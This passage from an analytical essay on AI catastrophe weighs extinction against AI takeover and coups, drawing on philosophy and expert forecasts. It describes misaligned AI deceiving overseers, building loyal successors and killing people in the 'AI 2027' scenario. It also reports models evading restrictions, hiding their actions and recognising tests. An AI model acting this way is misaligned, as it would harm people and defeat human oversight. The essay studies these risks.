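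Turning the question around makes optimists state their assumptions, but the arithmetic is much like Carlsmith's. Destruction still requires every item on a list to go wrong, so Soares's objection applies here too. The results also measure different things. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look thousands of years ahead and include deliberate misuse. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. By their definition, humanity would have survived if AI systems took over the government but left people largely free in their private lives. In Carlsmith's argument, the same world could count as permanent disempowerment, and so very probably as an existential catastrophe.

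### How many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who thought the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would miss most AI takeovers, guesses in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time. He puts the chance that a takeover would cause human extinction within 300 years at 25%. He calls the notes quick and the subject very speculative.

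The average comes from adding the cases where everyone dies to the deaths in the remaining cases, where he expects to lose about 35% of people:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

A takeover might kill almost nobody or almost everybody, so an average death toll of half of humanity isn't necessarily the most likely one. For someone who puts the chance of a takeover at 10%, these figures imply a 2.5% chance of extinction by this route.

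Greenblatt considers three reasons why AI systems might kill people. He thinks the largest danger is that they expand their industry until the Earth is unlivable, and gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction. They might also kill to win power or to keep it. A weaker AI is more dangerous here, because it might have to kill much of the population to be sure of winning, whereas a much stronger one could take control with little bloodshed. Failed attempts to take power could also be deadly. Finally, the systems might want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounted to death. He gives this a 4% chance of causing extinction.

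The main reason AI systems might spare people is that doing so would take little time and few resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans alive would probably delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. Even a slight concern for people left over from training might be enough, as might a deal with someone else who cared, such as an alien civilization. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion. An AI with only a slight motive might not preserve much else, since it could keep people in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

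One reader replied that the chance of even a slight motive is at most 10% to 15%, because developers skilled enough to make an AI really care about people would probably have prevented the takeover. With 15% instead of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is enough falls from 68% to 12%. The AI might also not see a billionth of everything it could reach as small, since that might be an entire galaxy.

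Whether people would survive a takeover therefore depends largely on whether a failed attempt at alignment would still leave the AI with some concern for them, and nobody has evidence on this from a system powerful enough to take over. Soares and Yudkowsky expect that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but Greenblatt finds this implausible. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance of billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

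### The two endings of "AI 2027"

The best-known story of a violent takeover is "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In 2027 its staff find signs that their latest system is misaligned, and a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide what to do while China is only a few months behind.

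In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using the system. The system designs a successor that is loyal to it, and that successor wins the trust of the government and the army. It makes a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart, and for a few years people enjoy an economic boom as robots build factories. Once the AIs no longer need people, they release biological weapons that kill almost everyone within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

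In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using the suspect system and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. The new systems are aligned, and humanity survives and grows rich. But the committee now controls a superintelligence, which gives its few members more power than any government in history. This poses many of the same dangers as an AI-enabled coup.

Greenblatt thinks the most likely result of a takeover is that misaligned systems rule and at least some people survive, but neither ending includes this outcome. The first ending also requires the AI to have almost no concern for people, since by then it has already won and could keep them alive with little effort.

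### What the events of 2026 add

The events of 2026 support Carlsmith's early premises much more than his later ones. Gains in autonomy, hacking and mathematics make the first premise more plausible, and competition among companies to sell systems with these abilities supports the second. Treating the first two premises as certain, while keeping Carlsmith's original figures for the other four, raises the overall probability from 5.1% to 9.9%.

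The breakouts of that summer are relevant to the third premise, as are tests in which models worked around restrictions or hid what they were doing. Developers were using systems that seemed safe enough, and the systems' behavior surprised them. But a model that breaks a rule to finish a task may not be pursuing lasting power over anyone. The damage was far below a trillion dollars, and people could stop the systems involved. That is encouraging evidence that people can correct today's models, but it is little evidence about models that could plan around the people trying to stop them.

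Sienicki and Sienicki compare how fast AI abilities grow with how fast people get better at controlling them. Abilities can grow faster than control for a while without disaster if the safeguards started with some margin. An incident shows that a particular safeguard failed, but nobody has an agreed way to measure how much margin is left.

Good behavior is also hard to interpret, because some models can now tell when people are testing them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is like Alex, and that a safe model passes a test 99% of the time. If a model like Alex passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is like Alex to 2.5%. If a model like Alex recognizes the test and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 18.5%.

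## Which outcomes are worse

In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". He was writing in a personal capacity to support Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The phrase does not specify which other outcomes would be similarly bad.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks which outcomes that phrase covers. He treats a risk as the product of the hazard, the value of whatever it threatens (the exposure), and how vulnerable that is to the hazard. In a warning about extinction, the exposure is every human life from that point on. A warning that AI will dominate people involves a different exposure and requires different evidence. Research on engineered viruses is relevant to the first warning. For the second, Benthall would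 look at how people have dominated one another in the past and whether people could sabotage the supply of energy and parts that AI systems need. A claim that combines the two warnings is hard to refute, because a good argument against the extinction warning doesn't address the warning about domination.

The wording is older than Marks's post. Fortune (2026) describes a 2022 survey in which AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction "or similarly severe outcomes". The survey's actual question was more specific, since it at least named the alternative to extinction as "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Marks's phrase would also have a meaning under Greaves's definition, which uses extinction as its benchmark.

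Paul Christiano's warning that month was clearer, because it kept the permanent loss of control separate from the deaths that might follow.

### Three measures of severity

One can rank the outcomes by how many people alive today they kill, whether anyone could reverse them, or how much of the future's value they destroy. In the table below, the 35% death toll for takeovers that don't end in extinction is Greenblatt's guess. The 100% figures are for literal extinction, and the other percentages are invented.

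| Outcome | Share of people killed | Could people reverse it? | Share of the future's value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal extinction | 100% | No | 100% |
| Near-extinction with likely recovery | Nearly 100% | Probably, over thousands of years | 20% |
| Unrecoverable collapse | 90% | No | 95% |
| AI takeover that leaves survivors | 35% | No | 80% |
| Permanent coup | 0.1% | No | 50% |
| Coup that collapses after 20 years | 0.1% | Yes | Under 1% |
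| Comfortable world under AI control | 0% | No | 40% |
| Permanent suffering on a vast scale | 0% | No | Over 100% |

Near-extinction ranks second by deaths, but it is one of only two outcomes that people could reverse, and it destroys less of humanity's future than an outcome in which everyone survives and lives comfortably. Permanent suffering ranks lowest by deaths but highest by value lost, because a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. Only literal extinction ranks at or near the top on every measure, which may be why people compare the other outcomes to it.

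Reversibility is the least useful measure on its own. A permanent change to the calendar would be harmless, while humanity could recover fully from a war that killed four billion people. Permanence matters because it multiplies any harm by the length of the future.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes:

1. peace;
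2. a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100%.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few would dispute that each is worse than the one before. Parfit thought most people would see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

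His reason is that most of human history could still be to come. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that billion years were a single day, 10,000 years of civilization would take up less than a second. The second war would eliminate the long future that survivors of the first could still have.

Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret the loss of all the happy lives that nobody will live. People who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, and care more about science, art and progress toward a just world, would object to losing what later centuries might have achieved. Parfit had high hopes for non-religious ethics, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

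The size of the second gap depends on what one counts. Matthew Rendall, of the University of Nottingham, cites an estimate that the war that kills everyone would be about a million times worse than the other. He also cites Richard Posner's 2004 estimate, made "very conservatively", that extinction would cost $600 trillion. That is a little over $90,000 for each person alive at the time, without counting anyone born later.

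During the Cold War, people asked whether it was better to be "red or dead", meaning to accept communist rule or risk a nuclear war. McMahan (1986) objected that this question leaves out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the effects of a nuclear war on later generations. A comparison between an AI-enabled coup and extinction should also count later generations, because they too would have to live under the regime.

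Parfit's ranking depends on whether the survivors of the 99% war would have a good chance of recovery. Let *q* be that chance, and let *F* be the value of the future, which on Parfit's view is so large that one can ignore the deaths themselves. The average loss from the 99% war is then (1 − *q*)*F*, and killing the last 1% loses a further *qF*. The second loss is larger than the first only if *q* is above one half.

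For a war that simply ends, *q* may well be that high. One percent of today's population is 83 million people, far more than Rodriguez thinks humanity needs to survive, though rebuilding an advanced civilization is harder than surviving. Suppose instead that AI systems did the killing and still rule the planet. If the 83 million survivors had only a 2% chance of ever regaining their freedom, and their future was worth little without it, nearly all the loss would have happened before humanity went extinct.

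### People who would never be born

Many philosophers reject Parfit's ranking because they think an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. They count harm to people who exist now or who will exist whatever happens, but not the absence of happy people who never come into existence, since there is nobody to miss out. Parfit's first war would kill about 8.2 billion people today, and the second would kill 83 million more. On this view, the difference between peace and the first war is therefore 99 times larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit said most people believe the first difference is larger.

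Someone who counts only people who will exist anyway must ignore nearly all the harm that a permanent dictatorship does to later generations. The coup that established it would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries hardly anyone alive would have existed without the coup. If their lives under the dictatorship are still worth living, the coup hasn't made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

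Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He thought there must be an objection to policies that cause disasters in the distant future, but admitted he hadn't found the principle behind it. He wrote that people should, if possible, hide the problem from officials who decide about nuclear energy, because the officials would be more likely to choose well if they falsely believed that a risky policy was against the interests of its later victims.

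A popular compromise is to count misery in future lives as bad, whoever lives them, without counting the creation of extra happy people as good. On this view, extinction is bad mainly because of the deaths, while a permanent tyranny in which billions of people suffer could be much worse.

The compromise leaves open how suffering adds up. Parfit imagines one hell in which ten people suffer agony for 50 years and another in which ten million people suffer the same agony for a day less. The first hell is worse if we judge by the average life, because each person suffers a day longer. Parfit thinks it is much more plausible that the extra victims outweigh the extra day, and that extra suffering is never less bad because there is already so much of it. If so, there is no limit to how bad suffering could make an outcome.

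Parfit also found a problem with views that put no limit on how bad suffering can be but cap how much good extra happy lives can add in any period. Suppose nearly everyone in a huge population flourishes, but one person in ten billion has a painful disease and a life not worth living. On such a view, if the population is large enough, the suffering outweighs the capped happiness and it would be better if nobody existed during that period, which Parfit found impossible to believe.

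### Weighing present lives against the future

One can turn the disagreement into a simple formula. Let *D* be the share of people killed, *L* the share of the future's value lost, and *p* the weight on present lives, between 0 and 1. Then

$$\text{loss} = p\,D + (1-p)\,L$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A near-extinction from which humanity would probably recover kills almost everyone (*D* = 1) and loses a fifth of the future's value (*L* = 0.2). A permanent coup kills one person in a thousand (*D* = 0.001), about 8.3 million people, and loses half of the future's value (*L* = 0.5).

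| Weight on present lives (*p*) | Loss from near-extinction | Loss from permanent coup | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Coup |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.45 | Coup |
| 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.39 | About equal |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Near-extinction |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 | Near-extinction |

The two losses are equal when 0.2 + 0.8*p* = 0.5 − 0.499*p*, which gives a *p* of about 0.23. Someone who gives present lives more weight than that should prefer the coup, and someone who gives them less should prefer the disaster that kills nearly everyone.

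The tipping point also depends on the facts. If the coup destroyed 90% of the future's value, it would be the worse outcome up to a *p* of about 0.41. If the survivors of near-extinction had a poorer chance of recovery, so that *L* rose from 0.2 to 0.5, near-extinction would be worse at any weight above zero. Two people with the same values may therefore rank the outcomes differently because they disagree about facts such as how well survivors could farm.

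The formula has no separate term for the injustice of a coup or for the pain of people the new regime imprisons but doesn't kill. Someone who thinks a future under tyranny has negative value would have to set *L* above 1.

### Human rulers and AI rulers

A takeover destroys more or less of the future depending on who rules afterwards. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, compares takeover by a human who uses AI to seize the world to takeover by misaligned AI systems that seize it for themselves. Davidson leans toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad.

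Davidson first compares the average person with the average AI system. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life still does. Developers try to reward AI systems for being helpful, honest and kind, and can monitor them much more closely than society monitors people. He thinks current models already live up to human moral standards better than people do.

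But the people or AI systems that seize power are unlikely to be average. Suppose we score values on an invented scale where higher is better, and people average 0 while AI systems average 1. Both sets of scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for people and 3 for AI systems, because we know much less about what future systems will value. If only those scoring below −1 would seize power, the people in that group would average about −1.5 and the AI systems about −2.8. In this example, the AI systems that seize power have worse values than the people who do, even though AI systems have better values on average.

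Davidson partly discounts this argument because he thinks the decision to seize power depends more on respect for the law and other people's freedom than on how good someone's ultimate goals are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might have had more success giving it decent goals. A human who took over the world would probably be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and might also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson expects AI systems to be less prone to cruelty for its own sake. They might also avoid disastrous mistakes that a human ruler would make, although the human could ask an AI for advice.

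He gives two main reasons for doubt. First, a dictator who is completely secure has less to gain from mistreating people and might become kinder. Second, future AI systems may learn mostly from tasks that a computer grades, such as programming, which reward efficiency more than kindness. Such systems might waste much of the future on things that have no value to people.

Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong, where many readers objected. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought the argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Harder alignment makes an AI takeover more likely and gives the AI that takes over worse values. Another reader objected that a system like Cotra's Alex would also behave well in training.

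Several readers thought that AI rulers would be much more likely than human ones to cause extinction, since almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Another replied to one of them that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, and argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, but a dictator who could replace people with more agreeable machines might kill most of humanity. The first reader answered that most of what people want involves other people, even if they only want them to cower. More importantly, a tyranny that leaves people alive could still change for the better, unlike extinction.

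This answer is persuasive if the tyranny might end, but much weaker if AI has made the regime permanent. One reader found it reassuring that human rulers sleep, age and die, but another pointed out that a dictator with powerful AI might not have these weaknesses for long.

One person thought a dictator would care mainly about their immediate surroundings, so life in distant galaxies might be pleasant. Another replied that a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible would send machines to collect all the matter within reach, and would have no reason to leave any for other people.

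Most of these arguments concern how well each ruler would use the future, but the deaths caused by seizing power matter too. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill half of humanity on average. If it does, and a human coup kills one person in a thousand, the AI systems have to be better rulers to make up for the extra deaths. With a *p* of 0.2 and a human ruler who loses 50% of the future's value, the AI systems could lose no more than about 37% of that value for their takeover to be no worse than the coup.

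In his interview on AXRP, Davidson nevertheless ranked AI takeover as the most important danger from AI and coups as perhaps the second, ahead of terrorists with biological weapons. This is consistent with his note, because a danger's importance also depends on how likely it is. He put coups above bioterrorism partly because far more people want power than want everyone dead. Because so few people work on preventing coups, he thought extra effort there might do more good than extra effort on AI takeover.

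### How much future there is to lose

The case for giving the future a high weight relies on the future being very long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes that future happiness matters as much as present happiness, but argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should expect a fairly short future.

His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, assumes that every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and has the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

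$$v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

The future is worth 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%. If the lives of people alive today are worth about one century, their weight at a 20% risk is 0.2. That is close to the tipping point in the example above, so the coup would be only slightly worse than near-extinction. At a 0.1% risk, their weight would be 0.001, and the coup would be clearly worse.

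The model also implies, surprisingly, that the benefit of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Cutting the risk *r* by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it, so the benefit is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. Halving the risk is worth half the value of a century, whether the risk was 20% or 2%.

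Thorstad then assumes that each century is worth more than the last because the population and its welfare keep growing. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth can then be worth much more, but mainly when risk is low. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 49,950 times as much as the present century when risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much when risk is 20%.

The best way to reconcile high risk now with a long future is to suppose that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which risk becomes very low. Thorstad agrees that this could work if the dangerous period is short. If risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts 20.

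Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and one for a year. Either can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should do a lot to improve their odds, but the second will almost certainly die before the year is over and might do better to enjoy the time they have. Thorstad doubts that humanity's dangerous period will be short, because later technology will probably be even more powerful and nobody has shown that people will become wise enough to handle it.

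In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom had calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth at any time for a billion years, there would be 10¹⁶ lives in total. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk over the whole billion years as a single number that people today can change. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to get the risk below about two in a million per century and keep it there, but people today have little influence over most of those centuries.

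The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Humanity could survive a pandemic and still die out in a war. One study estimated that, in its most favorable model, a $250 billion program against biological threats would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raises the cost to between $50 and $200. That is no longer clearly better than the best health charities, which can save a year of life for roughly $100. The third mistake is to assume that the population will stay large, when ordinary demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion.

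*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that it is wrong to assume a constant risk from AI. It treats superintelligence as a danger that people go through once, whereas nuclear war is a danger for as long as the weapons exist. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence, much of the risk from it may be gone. A benevolent superintelligence might also protect people from other dangers.

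Uncertainty about the level of risk makes a long future more likely too. At a risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. But if there is a 50% chance that the true risk is only 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is about 18%. Calculating it from the average of the two risks gives only 0.4%, because the average leaves out the possibility that humanity is fairly safe.

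The reply suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that the figure was a subjective judgement. Even so, a 5% chance of surviving for a billion years gives an expected future of 500,000 centuries, compared with four in Thorstad's simplest model. With numbers like these, the ranking of outcomes depends almost entirely on the unlikely cases in which humanity's future is very long.

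Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. That possibility is central to comparing AI catastrophes, because a regime stable enough to prevent extinction for a billion years could also keep its faults for that long. Anyone who relies on such a regime to secure the long future has to care a great deal about who runs it, which makes a bad permanent coup look worse relative to a disaster from which people recover.

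Thorstad notes in his work on power-seeking that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that risk also weaken the case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive. But some reasons to prevent extinction don't depend on the far future. A 1% chance that AI kills everyone amounts to 83 million expected deaths among people already alive.

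## What experts and forecasters estimate

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from a fraction of 1% to 70%. Some of that range comes from real disagreement, but much of it comes from people estimating the chance of different outcomes by different dates. All of the estimates are judgements, because nobody can calculate these probabilities from past cases.

### A forecasting panel in 2026

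The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of leading AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel answers new questions in waves. The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered catastrophes, and the institute reports the results in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, which they defined as in the 2022 tournament: more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They did so for two scenarios. With slow progress, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

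| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the figure rises by four percentage points in the 20 years after 2030 and by five in the 50 years after that. The implied yearly risk therefore halves around mid-century, and it falls by about as much in the slow scenario. The experts seem to expect the danger to be greatest fairly soon and to persist at a lower level afterwards.

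Neither column is an overall forecast, because that also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Suppose someone shares the median view in both scenarios, puts the chance of rapid progress at *r*, and ignores anything in between. Their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

$$0.02\,(1-r) + 0.10\,r$$

which is 4% if *r* is 25% and 8% if *r* is 75%.

The experts also forecast catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, their median for 2100 was 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30%. Since the AI risk in that scenario was 2%, the total would be just under 7%. The risk from everything other than AI is therefore about 5% in both scenarios, although medians don't add up exactly. Some experts doubted that the two kinds of risk can be separated, because they expect AI to play some part in almost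 any future war or pandemic.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether any disaster would kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one could kill that many people. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released them.

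All three groups thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been far less worried than experts about AI killing a tenth of humanity. Their higher figure here suggests that they think serious AI accidents are likely and doubt mainly that the damage would become global.

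### People who work on existential risk

People who lead efforts to prevent existential catastrophes give much higher figures. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for such leaders, surveyed attendees about the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. No answer was below 5%, and nine were 70% or higher.

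The wording doesn't mention AI, so extinction through a nuclear war or a natural pandemic would count too. Attendees also understood disempowerment in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought the future might not be bad even then. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans of today's kind no longer existed. The 25% is therefore weak evidence of how likely the group thinks extinction is.

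The median attendee expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Most of the disagreement must come from other factors, such as how hard people think alignment is.

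People usually choose to work on existential risk because they already think it is high, so we would expect this group's median to be well above that of other experts.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. According to MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included academics, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at large companies. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments took no new precautions.

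The threshold for "catastrophic" is much lower here than in the forecasting studies. An outcome qualifies if it kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or does comparable harm to something like privacy or democracy. A disaster as expensive as Hurricane Katrina would qualify even if it killed no one.

| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 | With practical, cost-effective precautions |
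|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages are means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, while most other studies report medians. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew well.

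The risks shouldn't be added up, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in either of the first two rows, and one disaster could count under several rows. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but that calculation doesn't work for overlapping categories. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer it.

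Participants in the 2022 tournament gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they were forecasting an event that kills about 800 million people. The forecasting panel's question about smaller disasters is a closer match to the Delphi study. The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050 and, if one happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, which is below the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the panel's question required only 50 deaths. Some of the gap may come from harms to privacy and democracy, which only the Delphi study counts, but its participants do seem more worried about the next few years.

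### The warnings of September 2026

Several researchers at leading AI companies gave personal estimates after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Common Dreams reports Coxon's claim, which includes no probability, that many colleagues in the industry privately fear AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, estimated the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He called the risk from present models low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet.

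Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post and objects that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. The article describes Hubinger's estimate as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, although a decade from September 2026 ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over the decade would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

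Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and developers don't agree to slow down.

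Paul Christiano warned of a different outcome. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". "Meaningful risk" could mean a probability of 2% or 20%.

Researchers at these companies can see models that the public can't, which is a good reason to listen to them. But the estimates come from those who chose to speak up, so they aren't reliable evidence of what a typical colleague believes.

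### Earlier surveys

For the views of AI researchers in general, the best source is still a survey from October 2023, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in a journal two years later. It covers 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Most of them received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

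- 1,321 people estimated the chance that AI would ever cause it, and their median was 5%;
- 655 people estimated the chance within the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%;
- 661 people estimated the chance that it would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%.

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through all AI causes combined. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people different wordings of the question, so mentioning loss of control probably raised estimates by bringing a vivid danger to mind.

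All respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects would be if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites the similar answers to all four questions as evidence that the finding is robust. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

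The 5% median has also been fairly stable. It was the same in 2016 and 2022, though a different team found 2% in 2019. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though respondents overall expected such machines 13 years sooner.

People with a special interest in the field are more pessimistic than published researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, roughly junior AI professionals, most of whom expected machines of this kind by 2040. Three-quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while 38% of the published researchers in 2023 gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

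Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This is compatible with the AI Impacts median of 5%, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The open question shows which danger comes to mind first, whereas AI Impacts asked people how likely they thought one particular danger was.

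*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The models gave about 10%, compared with the human researchers' median of 5%. Their answers aren't independent, since the models learned from much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the human surveys.

The 2022 tournament treated death separately from disempowerment. AI experts gave a median of 12% for an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, by 2100 and 3% for AI-caused extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. Superforecasters gave 2.13% and 0.38%. By these medians, roughly a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction for the experts, and a little over a sixth for the superforecasters. The groups therefore differed much more on how likely a catastrophe was than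 on how likely it was to end in extinction.

Grace and colleagues give 95% intervals for the extinction medians of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters. The tournament had so few AI experts that a different selection could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. Experts on existential risk in general, of whom there were only 15, gave 4.75%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave 9% for catastrophes from any cause, while all the experts together gave 20%.

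In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, worried participants put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved much toward the other. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions for settling the dispute would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

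The same people agreed far more about whether AI would do severe harm within 1,000 years, by causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The worried group's estimate had been about 170 times the sceptics', but with a longer deadline and a broader outcome it was only a third higher. The sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, but they evidently didn't think it was harmless.

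*Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports the answers of 75 researchers in AI safety or governance, who assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and estimated how it had happened. The options included takeover by a single superintelligence, takeover by many influence-seeking systems, a gradual loss of control as AI pursued poor measures of what people want, war, and deliberate misuse. The respondents disagreed a great deal about which was most likely, and most had little confidence in their answers.

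### The estimates side by side

Percentages for groups are medians unless the table says otherwise.

| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
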